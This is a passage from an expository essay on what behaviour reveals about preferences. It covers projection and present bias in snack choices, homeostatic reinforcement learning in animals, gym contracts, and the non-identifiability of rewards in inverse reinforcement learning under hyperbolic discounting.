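The plans still had some effect. Among people who had planned to eat fruit, 82% of those who were hungry on the day gave it up, compared with about 65% of those who were full. These rates depended little on how hungry people had been when they made the plan a week earlier. People who chose while full had planned fruit more often, so more of them ended up eating it.

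Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it. People are probably also more tired at five o'clock than after lunch, which may make chocolate more attractive. The same problem arose with Ben's afternoon cake. Some people may have asked for fruit to make a good impression, since choosing for next week required no sacrifice that day. By Strack and Taubinsky's standard, 70 switches out of 99 don't strictly rule out that people had consistent preferences and learned something in the meantime. But it is hard to think of news that would reach most office workers on an ordinary day and push nearly all of them towards chocolate.

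### Imagining another state

The economist George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that hunger, fear, sexual arousal and tiredness, which he called visceral factors, strongly affect what people want and can change within minutes. In his view, people in one of these states struggle to imagine being in another, much as they struggle to understand someone else's feelings.

Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein and two colleagues in which participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after trying it, apparently because they underestimated how curious the quiz would make them.

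In 2003 Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this type of mistake projection bias and gave it a formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

A person with α = 0 predicts their future tastes correctly, and one with α = 1 assumes their tastes won't change. *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences* gives the example of hungry people who overspend at the supermarket because they expect their hunger to last.

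The snack choices give a rough estimate of α. On average, present hunger raised unhealthy choices by 19 percentage points and expected hunger by 33. If these are the two parts of one effect of hunger, α is 19 / (19 + 33), or about 0.37. This calculation uses the percentage of people who chose a snack as a measure of how much each person wanted it, so it shows only that people made most, but not all, of the necessary adjustment.

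People sometimes overestimate how much their tastes will change. In other experiments that Read and van Leeuwen cite, people expected to tire of repeated foods and music much faster than they did, and planned for more variety than they later wanted. A single value of α therefore can't describe every kind of change. The bias towards the present state may be limited to states such as hunger and pain, which are hard to remember once they have passed.

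### The same hunger, a different choice

Projection bias can't explain why people who were hungry both when they planned and when they ate chose less fruit than they had planned. Read and van Leeuwen explain this change with present bias. Both snacks arrive at the same moment, but the pleasure of chocolate is immediate, while much of the benefit of fruit comes later.

In their example, fruit is worth 25 units in the period when someone eats it and 200 in the next, while chocolate is worth 100 in each period. Delayed benefits count for half. When she chooses what to eat now, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. When she chooses one period ahead, both benefits are delayed, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100. She therefore plans to eat fruit but takes the chocolate when the time comes.

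Read and van Leeuwen compare the hungry planners to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. The planners were hungry when they chose, as they would be the next week, but they were willing to exercise self-control only later. The researchers also expected women to switch more than men, because an earlier survey had found that more women regarded sweet foods as pleasurable but unhealthy. Women did choose significantly more unhealthy snacks than men did on the day, but not in advance.

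Later work supports the idea that people change their choices on the day better than it supports a simple effect of hunger. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) studied two home grocery delivery programmes in areas with few places to buy fresh food, and found that people's advance orders differed substantially from their immediate choices. When people were allowed to commit to their advance orders, about half did. The most inconsistent people were less likely to commit, which suggests that many of them did not foresee that they would switch.

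*The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (2024) describes the evidence on hunger as mixed. In that study, hungry people chose indulgent foods more often than people who had eaten, but only if they were not very concerned about eating healthily. The 22 and 16 points from Amsterdam may therefore depend a good deal on who is choosing and what the alternatives are.

### Reward as a fall in drive

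The model of projection bias assumes that the value of food depends on hunger, but its formula doesn't specify how. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives the value of food from the body's needs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which bring the most reward, and its designer decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead calculate the reward from the state of the animal's body.

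They start with drive, the distance between the body's state and its set point, which is the level that the body needs to maintain. Let h be an animal's energy level, let the set point be 10, and let

d(h) = (10 − h)²

The reward for eating is the amount by which drive falls. If a portion of food adds 3 units of energy,

reward = d(h) − d(h + 3)

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
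|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same portion of food is worth a lot to a hungry animal and little to one that has nearly had enough. At an energy level of 9 it does harm, because it leaves the animal further above the set point than it was below it. No single value for the portion fits all three rows, but the function d is the same in each, so the animal has a fixed utility function over the states of its body, much as the robot car had one over miles driven.

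When an animal has several needs, Keramati and Gutkin calculate its drive by raising each deviation to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root. If n is greater than m, and m is greater than 1, one need can suppress another, so very thirsty animals should care less about food. For example, let n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose that a meal reduces hunger from 3 to 0. If the animal isn't thirsty, its drive falls from √(3⁴) = 9 to 0, so the meal is worth 9. If it also has a thirst of 4, its drive falls from √(3⁴ + 4⁴), about 18.4, to 16, so the same meal is worth only about 2.4.

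Because the model includes learning, it can respond before a disturbance arrives, which Powers's loop could not do. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature largely disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had apparently learned to warm up before the alcohol could cool them. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learn the same response, because warming up early reduces the total departure from the set point.

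### Salt, water and taste

Salt gives a clearer example than chocolate. Rats with normal sodium levels avoid strong salt water, but they drink it avidly after a drug has made them excrete sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models an earlier ten-minute test in which sodium-depleted rats could drink from two bottles. When the bottles held sodium and potassium solutions, only about a tenth of what the rats drank was potassium solution. When the bottles held sodium and lithium solutions, the rats drank about equal amounts of each, probably because the two taste alike to them.

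The simulated rats behaved the same way, but this isn't strong evidence for the theory. Duriez and colleagues had adjusted the simulations to match the potassium result and assumed that the simulated rats could not tell lithium from sodium by taste.

The comparison with dopamine is a better test, because the researchers did not use the dopamine measurements to fit the model. In the simulations, each drink produces a prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected. Many neuroscientists think dopamine cells signal this error. The simulated error was smaller for the last five doses of salt water than for the first five, and so was the dopamine response in real rats. Both were also strong for sodium and lithium but not for potassium. However, the comparison of early and late doses involved only five rats. The researchers also rescaled both signals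 to start at the same height, and they did not test a rival model on the same data.

The simulations suggest a further experiment in which sodium-depleted rats have only lithium to drink. They should drink it at first and then stop, because they learn that it doesn't raise their sodium level. A rat that simply valued the taste would continue.

Drive alone doesn't explain behaviour in other cases. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs, although both reduced their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that an animal uses the taste of food and water to estimate their effect on its body. This also explains why animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

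For very tasty foods, they add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. With T = 5, the portion that was worth −3 at an energy level of 9 is worth 2, so the animal eats even when it is nearly full. The Amsterdam workers seem to require something similar, since 70% of those who were full both times took an unhealthy snack. But T is a fixed value attached to a food, so this part of the explanation is an ordinary utility function.

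In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained simulated four-legged animals to find two kinds of food. The simulated animals reproduced three patterns that biologists have seen in real animals whose food has the wrong balance of nutrients. The researchers kept the reward function the same but gave the simulated animals a different metabolism for each pattern. The results therefore show that drive reduction can produce these patterns, but not that it does so in nature.

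A test on live animals could distinguish the theory from simpler feedback models. Suppose each press of a lever suddenly delivers an eighth as much food as before. In a simple feedback model, the animal presses whenever its energy falls below the set point, so it switches straight to a faster steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin predict a short burst of pressing before it settles at the faster rate, because the animal waits as long as usual, gets much less food than it expected, and then has to catch up.

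### Why the theory needs discounting

Keramati and Gutkin show that an animal that maximises discounted reward also keeps its discounted deviation from the set point as small as possible. Suppose an animal starts with drive d₀, passes through states with drives d₁ and d₂, and reaches the set point on the third step. Its discounted reward is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²d₂

Collecting the terms for each drive gives

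d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂)

The last bracket is the discounted deviation. The same cancellation works for a path of any length that ends at the set point. Since d₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the path with the largest reward has the smallest discounted deviation.

If γ = 1, the second term disappears and every such path earns d₀. For example, one animal's energy level goes from 4 to 7 and then 10, while another's falls from 4 to 2 before it reaches 10. Both earn 36, because the second animal loses 28 on the way down and gains 64 on the way up. With γ = 0.9, the direct path earns 36 − 0.1 × 9 = 35.1 and the detour earns 36 − 0.1 × 64 = 29.6. Without discounting, the animal would have no reason to avoid near-starvation as long as it recovered later. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) also notes that the result requires discounting.

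Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion that physiological stability explains why animals discount is too strong, because the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a fall in drive. An animal that added up its deviations would prefer a total of 9 to a total of 64 even without discounting. The argument also works for any γ below 1, including 0.999, so it can't explain the steep discounting of a pigeon that gives up a larger meal to avoid a four-second wait.

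### With a hyperbola instead

Keramati and Gutkin's proof that reward and stability are equivalent covers only exponential discounting, although they write that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic. Without discounting, all paths to the set point give the same total reward, and almost any discount function breaks this tie. But the equivalence fails for hyperbolic discounting, as the following algebra, which is not in their paper, shows.

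Let D(t) be any discount function with D(0) = 1. The discounted reward is the sum of D(t) × (dₜ − dₜ₊₁). Each later drive appears twice in this sum, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. If we collect these terms as before, we get

d₀ − [D(0) − D(1)] × d₁ − [D(1) − D(2)] × d₂ − …

The weight on each deviation is the drop in the discount function from one step to the next, D(t) − D(t+1). For the hyperbola with k = 1, D(t) is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the first deviation counts three times as much as the second. If an animal discounted the deviations themselves, the weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the first deviation would count twice as much as the second.

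The two sets of weights are proportional only if D(t) − D(t+1) is always the same fraction of D(t). D(t+1) is then also a fixed fraction of D(t), which is exponential discounting. Exponential discounting keeps Strotz's planner consistent, and it is therefore also the only discount function for which seeking reward and discounting deviations always give the same ranking.

Suppose a person with an energy level of 4 can have a sugary snack or a proper meal. The snack takes her to 8, then down to 6, then to 10 at dinner. The meal takes her to 7, then 8, then 10. Her squared deviations from 10 before she reaches it are 4 and 16 with the snack, and 9 and 4 with the meal. The table gives the weighted totals with k = 1, where lower is better.

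| What she minimises | Weights | Snack | Meal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lost reward, eating now | 1/2, 1/6 | 4.67 | 5.17 |
| Discounted deviation, eating now | 1, 1/2 | 12.00 | 11.00 |
| Lost reward, eating one step later | 1/6, 1/12 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

If she seeks reward, she takes the snack when it is available now. If she discounts the deviations themselves, she takes the meal. The last row shows what she plans if she seeks reward but has to wait one step before either option, with her energy at 4 in the meantime. The wait adds the same amount to both totals, so the table leaves it out. She plans to take the meal, but when the time comes she'll switch to the snack. An exponential discounter compares 4 + 16γ with 9 + 4γ however long the wait is, so she never switches.

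### The 2010 proposal in equations

The LessWrong proposal of 2010 combined a gap between experience and a reference value with a hyperbolic forecast. Keramati and Gutkin's model makes it possible to write it down. The person keeps a running average a of some experience, with τ again setting how slowly it changes. Her drive is the squared gap between this average and its reference value, d = (r − a)². For each option she predicts how d will change, and she chooses the option with the largest

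sum of D(t) × (dₜ − dₜ₊₁), with D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The model has three adjustable parameters, r, τ and k, not counting any error term. The commenter doesn't make clear whether people discount the fall in drive or the drive itself. The difference wouldn't matter with exponential discounting, but with hyperbolic discounting the person in the table takes the snack under one reading and not the other.

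Maya, for example, likes two hours of company a day. After three days alone, her average is 0.84 and her drive is about 1.34. With τ = 4, a four-hour party tonight would raise her average to 1.63 and cut her drive to about 0.13, so the party is worth about 1.2. If she had seen friends as usual, her average would be 2, and the same party would raise it to 2.5 and be worth −0.25. Company may not actually work this way. Keramati and Gutkin call extending their theory to social rewards, which have no known regulatory system in the body, an unsolved problem.

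In the snack experiment, the drive part can explain why people planned more unhealthy snacks for an afternoon when they would be hungry than for one when they would be full. It can also explain why hungry people took more of these snacks on the day than full people did (90% against 76%). The hyperbola can explain why people switched away from fruit on the day, including those who were equally hungry both times.

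Neither part explains why present hunger affected choices for next week. Someone who forecasts her drive correctly bases her choice on next Tuesday's hunger, not today's. Discounting reduces next week's rewards in the same way whether or not she has just eaten. The running average doesn't explain this either. If it covers several days, it will hardly differ between lunchtime and late afternoon, so hunger should have no effect on any of the choices. If it covers a few hours, it will stop including today's hunger long before next week.

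The model therefore needs a mistake in the forecast as well, and projection bias supplies one. With α at 0.37, a person whose energy level is now 9 but will be 4 when the food arrives predicts that three units of food will be worth

0.63 × 27 + 0.37 × (−3) = 15.9

when they will be worth 27. A person at 4 now who will be at 9 predicts 0.63 × (−3) + 0.37 × 27 = 8.1, and orders food that she won't want. This combination reproduces all the main results of the snack experiment, but it needs a state, a discount function and a biased forecast to do so. Nobody seems to have fitted the combination to people's choices and compared it with simpler models.

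### A thirsty mouse in a maze

Researchers inferring an animal's goals from its movements usually can't observe how hungry or thirsty it is. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward for each place or action stays the same throughout the record. This is a poor assumption when an animal drinks, because water becomes less rewarding as its thirst falls.

Suppose a mouse can visit a water spout or explore, and exploring is always worth 0. Water is worth 2 when the mouse is thirsty and −2 when it has drunk enough, and the mouse spends half its time in each state. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it chooses water 88% of the time when thirsty and 12% otherwise, which averages to half the time overall. An observer who fits one fixed reward concludes that water is worth 0 and that the mouse doesn't care whether it drinks.

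Recording more visits would only make the observer more confident in this mistake. The fixed model gives every choice a probability of 50%, while a model that accounted for the mouse's thirst would give the mouse's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 69%. If the observer watched only the first hour, when the mouse was thirsty, the observer would infer that the value of water is 2, and would then expect a mouse that had drunk its fill to choose water 88% of the time.

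Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow dealt with changing goals in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022). They write the reward for being at place s at time t as

reward(s, t) = w₁(t) × map₁(s) + w₂(t) × map₂(s) + …

Each map gives every place in the maze a fixed value. One map might give a high value to the water spout and another to the way home. The weights change gradually, and the method estimates the maps and the weights together from the animal's path.

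They applied it to recordings that Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021 of mice exploring a branching maze in the dark for several hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water at the end of one branch. Another ten had already drunk plenty and got no water in the maze. The method produced interpretable maps for both groups.

A weight that changes over time describes the animal's motivation, but the cause of the change can still be unclear. If the weight on the water map falls during the night, the mouse may be less thirsty, but it may also be tired or have found something else to explore. The spout in this maze also gave no water for 90 seconds after each drop, so even a thirsty mouse had a good reason to leave. Comparing the two groups doesn't identify the cause, because they differed both in thirst and in whether the maze contained water. Letting the weights change also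 adds many adjustable numbers, as Powers did when he gave his model a separate reference value for every moment. Ashwood and colleagues limit this freedom by treating sudden changes in the weights as unlikely.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Reward and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (2025), by Jingyang Ke and colleagues, models an animal as switching between several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. Rewards and choices can also depend on where the animal has recently been. On simulated and real animal data, the method did better than versions without this dependence on history. The dependence brings the model closer to one based on the body's state, because thirst also results from past events. But thirst depends on what a mouse has drunk over hours, so its last few locations would capture it only in part.

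An observer who knows when the mouse drank could use Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward. The animal's water level falls at some steady rate and rises with each drop, and the reward for drinking is the resulting fall in drive. The observer then has to estimate a starting level, a set point, a rate of loss and a scale, instead of a weight for every moment. To compare the two approaches, an experimenter could let some of the thirsty mice drink before they enter the maze and leave the spout working. If thirst determines the weight on water, these mice should show little interest in the spout from the start. If the weight depends on how long a mouse has been in the maze, they should visit the spout as often as the others.

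## Gym members who pay and stay away: how much choices can reveal

The contract a gym member signs beforehand gives some evidence of how often she expects to exercise, whereas a mouse's record shows only what it did. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) compared contracts with visits for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years.

At two of the clubs, the standard monthly fee was $70 to $85, and the monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or by letter. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Anyone could instead buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

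The 866 people who chose a monthly contract without an employer's subsidy paid an average of $75.26 a month over their first six months and came 4.36 times a month. They paid $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 a visit with a pass, and needed seven or eight visits a month to break even. With passes, 80% of them would have saved money. An injury could explain why one member came less than she had expected, but such bad luck should average out over a large group. Those who joined early enough to leave a long record spent an average of $1,423 each, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

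Monthly members also kept paying after they stopped coming. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. For a fifth of members, the gap was at least four months. After about 14 months, members who had started on a monthly contract were 17% more likely to be enrolled than those who had started on an annual one, even though they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time. By 27 months, the difference was not statistically significant.

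DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked gym-goers in a shopping mall how often they expected to go the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. The survey covered only 48 people, who didn't belong to the clubs in the study, so it is weaker evidence than the contract data. But it suggests that people choose a flat fee because they expect to go often.

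Monthly members go to the gym about once a week, but an economist who saw only their contracts, and assumed that people predict their own behaviour correctly, would conclude that they go about twice a week.

### Foreseeing one's own weakness

How a present-biased person plans for a later date depends on whether she knows about her bias. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguished naive people, who don't foresee their future bias, from sophisticated people, who do.

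*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example in which someone has to write a report on Thursday, Friday or Saturday, and it gets harder the longer she waits. Suppose the effort is 1, 1.5 and 2.25 on the three days, and effort today always feels twice as large as it is. On Thursday, a naive person compares 2 today with 1.5 tomorrow and decides to write the report on Friday. On Friday, she compares 3 with 2.25 and puts it off again, so she writes it on Saturday. A sophisticated person knows on Thursday that if she waits, she will put it off again on Friday. She therefore compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report on Thursday.

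When the reward comes first, foresight can make things worse. Suppose a bottle of wine would be worth 3 on Thursday, 5 on Friday and 8 on Saturday, and pleasure today counts double. On Thursday, a naive person plans to wait until Saturday, since 8 is more than 6, but on Friday she compares 10 with 8 and opens the bottle. A sophisticated person foresees on Thursday that she would open it on Friday, so she compares 6 now with 5 then and drinks the wine on Thursday, when it is worth only 3.

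In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, naive people sometimes start a task and give up partway, but sophisticated people never do, because they can predict whether they will finish. Joining a gym and then not going looks like an abandoned task, but it may not show that the member was naive, because the model leaves out surprises such as a job change or a knee injury.

### Why members cancel late

Naivety can also explain why people take so long to cancel. Suppose a member pays $70 a month and goes four times, wasting about $1 a day compared with using passes. Cancelling takes effort she would pay $15 to avoid, and she counts everything after today at 70% of its value. Cancelling today costs her $15, while cancelling tomorrow seems to cost 0.7 × ($15 + $1) = $11.20. She therefore decides to cancel tomorrow and, if she is naive, makes the same decision every day.

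A sophisticated member would foresee that she would keep putting it off. She would accept a delay of six days, because 0.7 × (15 + 6) is 14.7, which is less than 15, but not a delay of seven, because 0.7 × (15 + 7) is 15.4.

DellaVigna and Malmendier assumed that the effort of cancelling varies from day to day around an average of $15, with a standard deviation of about $2. A naive member with this bias cancels only when the effort falls below about $10.80, which happens on roughly one day in sixty. Their own calculation gave an average delay of over 60 days and a 20% chance of waiting more than four months, both close to what members did. Sophisticated members would have cancelled within 15 days on average, even if they had given the future only half its value.

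The close fit depends partly on how much the effort varies. If its standard deviation is $4, easy days come more often, and by the same calculation the naive member cancels after about 12 days. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that the naive model stops matching the data when the effort varies much more than they assumed.

They considered several other explanations:

- Some people may like a predictable bill, but a dislike of risk should hardly matter for sums this small.
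- Paying per visit may be a nuisance, but buying a pass took only a short form, and the nuisance would have to be worth over $70.
- Members may forget to cancel. But people who knew they were forgetful would prefer a contract that expires, and about 90% of those who chose a flat fee took the monthly one.
- A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee on purpose, because it makes each later visit free. This could explain the $17 a visit but not the long delay in cancelling.
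- Staff may have talked people into the monthly contract. Members of one health insurance plan had been told that they could pay $6 a visit, however, and those who took a monthly contract still paid $10.31.

A single cause would also explain why members who paid more per visit took longer to cancel, though the correlation was only about 0.19. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the cause. This could mean that people are naive about their self-control, but it could equally mean that they overestimate how efficient they will be, for example because they always expect next month to be less busy. Both kinds of overconfidence lead to the same contracts, visits and cancellations, so these data can't distinguish between them.

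### One gym, three choosers

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a hypothetical gym to examine what an observer could learn about a person's preferences from unlimited data on her choices. She first joins or goes home. If she joins, she then exercises or goes home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefit one step later. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefit 30, and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + t).

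Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home. Once she has joined, exercise is immediate and its benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

- A resolute person keeps to the ranking she had at the start. She joins and exercises.
- A naive person joins because she expects to exercise, and then goes home.
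- A sophisticated person knows that she would go home after joining. Joining would therefore cost her 1 and bring nothing, so she doesn't join.

An exponential discounter would have no such conflict. Skalse and Abate prove that the three ways of choosing then coincide.

With noise added, each person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, where β is unrelated to present bias. The naive person joins with probability 73%, because joining seems worth 1 more than going home. An observer watches many such people and knows that exercise has a reward of −16 and going home a reward of 0. He assumes that they discount exponentially with γ = 0.9 and infers the rewards for joining and for the benefit of exercise.

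| Chooser | Joins | Exercises after joining | Inferred reward for joining | Inferred benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% | −0.8 | 20.0 |
| Naive | 73% | 27% | +1.0 | 16.7 |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | −1.0 | 16.7 |
| True values | | | −1.0 | 30.0 |

(For the resolute person, exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 even after she has joined. Skalse and Abate's printed formula seems to leave out the weight on the −16, which would contradict their own definition.)

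An observer would take the resolute person for an ordinary exponential discounter and underestimate how much she gets out of exercise. The observer would take the sophisticated person for someone who doesn't find exercise worth the effort, and so would not expect her to pay for a contract that forced her to go to the gym, although she would.

The naive person misleads him most. He assumes she can predict her own behaviour, so he thinks she knew when she joined that she would probably stay away. He has to conclude that she likes being a member for its own sake. DellaVigna and Malmendier considered and rejected that explanation for real members, partly because a ten-visit pass also comes with a card. Changing γ doesn't correct this error. With γ = 0.5, he infers the benefit of exercise correctly but still infers a reward of +1 for joining.

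### Three reward functions, one set of choices

The observer can't work out the person's rewards even if he knows everything about how she chooses: that she is naive, that her discount function is 1/(1 + t), and how noisy her choices are.

Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s, as the chooser herself counts the future. Under the Boltzmann rule only the differences between actions matter, so adding the same amount to every action in a situation leaves her choices unchanged. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when

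Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ, called a potential, that depends on the situation but not on the action. Skalse and Abate call this naive or sophisticated potential shaping, depending on the chooser. They prove that unlimited observations of a naive or sophisticated person fix her reward function up to such a change, and no further. They also prove that for any potential there is a reward function that produces the change. One can find it by working backwards from the last step.

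For exponential discounting there is a simple formula. The new reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

R₂ = R₁ + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each potential appears twice along a path, first as γ·Φ(s′) and then, one step later, as −Φ(s′). The second is discounted by one more factor of γ, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, every path from the same starting point changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(start), and no choice changes. For any discount function D, the terms cancel only if D(t + 1) = D(t) · D(1) at every step. This is Strotz's condition, so the formula works only for exponential discounting.

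Under all three reward functions in the next table, a naive hyperbolic discounter joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. Going home without joining is always worth 0. The last column gives the best plan for someone with the same rewards who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9.

| | Join | Exercise | Go home after joining | Benefit | Best plan with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
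| A | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 | join and exercise |
| B | 11 | −40 | −24 | 30 | don't join |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | join and don't go |

Reward function B adds 12 to joining and takes 24 from whatever she does next. She gives the next step half weight, so the two changes cancel for her. For an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the later loss of 24 counts as 21.6 and outweighs the 12. Under C, she gets nothing from exercise but likes being a member. An observer who wanted to advise her as if she were a patient, consistent person could therefore give any of three recommendations, each based on a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly.

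Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies to any environment with a fixed limit on the number of steps, provided at least one action affects the chance of reaching some situation before the end. Nearly all environments with such a limit meet this condition. Unless D(1)/D(0) equals γ, for every reward function there is another reward function that produces the same behaviour but a different best plan under exponential discounting with γ. The theorem does not apply to someone with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and an observer interested in γ = 0.5, because both discount the first step by half. Another of their theorems covers that case. It applies whenever the two discount functions differ at any delay the environment allows, but it only shows that the problem arises in some environments.

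### What the theorems assume

The problem also arises without hyperbolic discounting. The theorem applies to a person who discounts exponentially at 0.8 if the observer wants to know what would be best at 0.9. In both cases, the observer can't carry the person's rewards over to a different discount function. Skalse and Abate call the exponential plan "the correct optimal policy", but whether it is correct for a hyperbolic discounter is a philosophical question outside the scope of their mathematics.

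Keeping her own discount function doesn't always solve the problem either. A and C both use D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and produce the same naive behaviour. Yet when she joins, the plan she would most like to follow is to exercise under A and to stay at home under C. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't cover this comparison, but the example shows that an observer can't always tell whether a naive person has failed to do what she wanted.

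The theorems also allow any reward function, however strange, so they prove that a rival reward function exists but not that a believable one does. Under B, going home is worth 0 before she joins and −24 afterwards. Guilt about wasting the fee might explain some of that difference, but most people would reject B as implausible. Anyone who knows that she enjoys being fit can reject C.

The other assumptions are more technical. The number of steps must have a fixed limit, because the hyperbola's weights add up to infinity over an endless future, and choices must follow the Boltzmann rule. Skalse and Abate don't work out exactly what a resolute person's behaviour reveals, because her choices can depend on the date while the reward function can't. They also didn't test any of this on people.

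Economists have worked on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) arrived at nearly the same equations but interpret the noise differently. Economists usually assume that a member who stays at home has a reason the observer can't see, such as a headache, and is therefore making her best choice. IRL researchers often treat the noise as mistakes. The formula predicts the same percentages either way, but only the second interpretation gives the observer grounds for thinking she would want help.

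A common solution in economics is to set the reward for one action, such as staying at home, to zero in every situation. This rules out B but not C. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that some questions can be answered without doing this. If people discount exponentially at a known rate, their choices determine the difference in value between any two ways of behaving, even though they don't determine the rewards. This is because every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount, which cancels out as described above. But van der Laan and colleagues have to take γ as known, since finding it from choices requires further assumptions or other data.

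The ambiguity also matters less when the aim is to imitate behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers at Google fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and used it to improve route recommendations. If new journeys resemble the old ones and people discount them in the same way, it may not matter which of several equivalent reward functions the model contains.

### Assuming the wrong discount function

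Skalse and Abate do not cover the case where the observer assumes the wrong discount function, which they leave to further work. The first table gives one example of how badly this can mislead the observer. For general results, they point to their earlier papers, including *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which found that even slight errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

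Potential shaping helps explain why. Suppose a person discounts at 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.89. Adding 1,000 to the reward for an action and subtracting 1,000/0.90, or about 1,111, from the reward at the next step doesn't change what she does. At 0.89, the later loss counts as about 989, so the observer values the two changes together at 11 instead of 0. In the gym example, 11 would be more than enough to change the recommendation. The error is so large because nothing in the mathematics limits the size of the rewards. An observer who could safely assume that no reward was larger than 30 would make a much smaller mistake.

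### Changing the delay

The observer can learn more by watching the same person in a second environment. Suppose the club also sells memberships that start one step later. For a naive hyperbolic discounter, joining is then worth 1.17 under A, 5.17 under B and 1 under C, so she would join 76%, 99% or 73% of the time. B is easy to recognise, but separating A from C would take data from hundreds of people.

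Different delays can also reveal that the observer has assumed the wrong discount function. Suppose a sponsor replaces the benefit of exercise with a prize worth 30, and pays it one, two, three or four steps after the visit. Once she has joined, exercising is worth

−1, −6, −8.5 and −10

The differences between neighbouring values are 5, 2.5 and 1.5. Under exponential discounting, each difference would be γ times the one before it. But the second difference is 0.5 times the first and the third is 0.6 times the second, so no exponential discounter would choose this way. If the observer had used only the first two delays and assumed γ = 0.9, he would have estimated the prize at 56 and the cost of exercise at 51 without noticing anything wrong.

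This method needs a lot of data, because when exercising is worth −10, she does it only about once in 22,000 opportunities. The observer also has to assume that the prize is worth 30 whenever it arrives, which is doubtful for money. A club can delay a prize but not the health benefits of exercise. Skalse and Abate mention work by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch on combining environments, but that work assumes exponential discounting.

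The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had reached a similar conclusion in 2002. They showed that choices alone don't determine both the discount factor and the rewards, but that it helps to have something that changes a person's future prospects without changing what she gets today. The sponsor's delays have this effect. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord later found that even then, more than one discount factor may be possible. With Fedor Iskhakov, they extended the approach to present-biased people, which adds a parameter to estimate.

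### Dates and commitments

The date on which someone completes a task is not enough to show that they procrastinated. Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack proved this in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021) for a task with a deadline, whose costs and benefits vary at random from day to day. If the observer knows nothing about how the costs and benefits vary, a person with time-consistent preferences could have produced any pattern of completion dates that present bias can.

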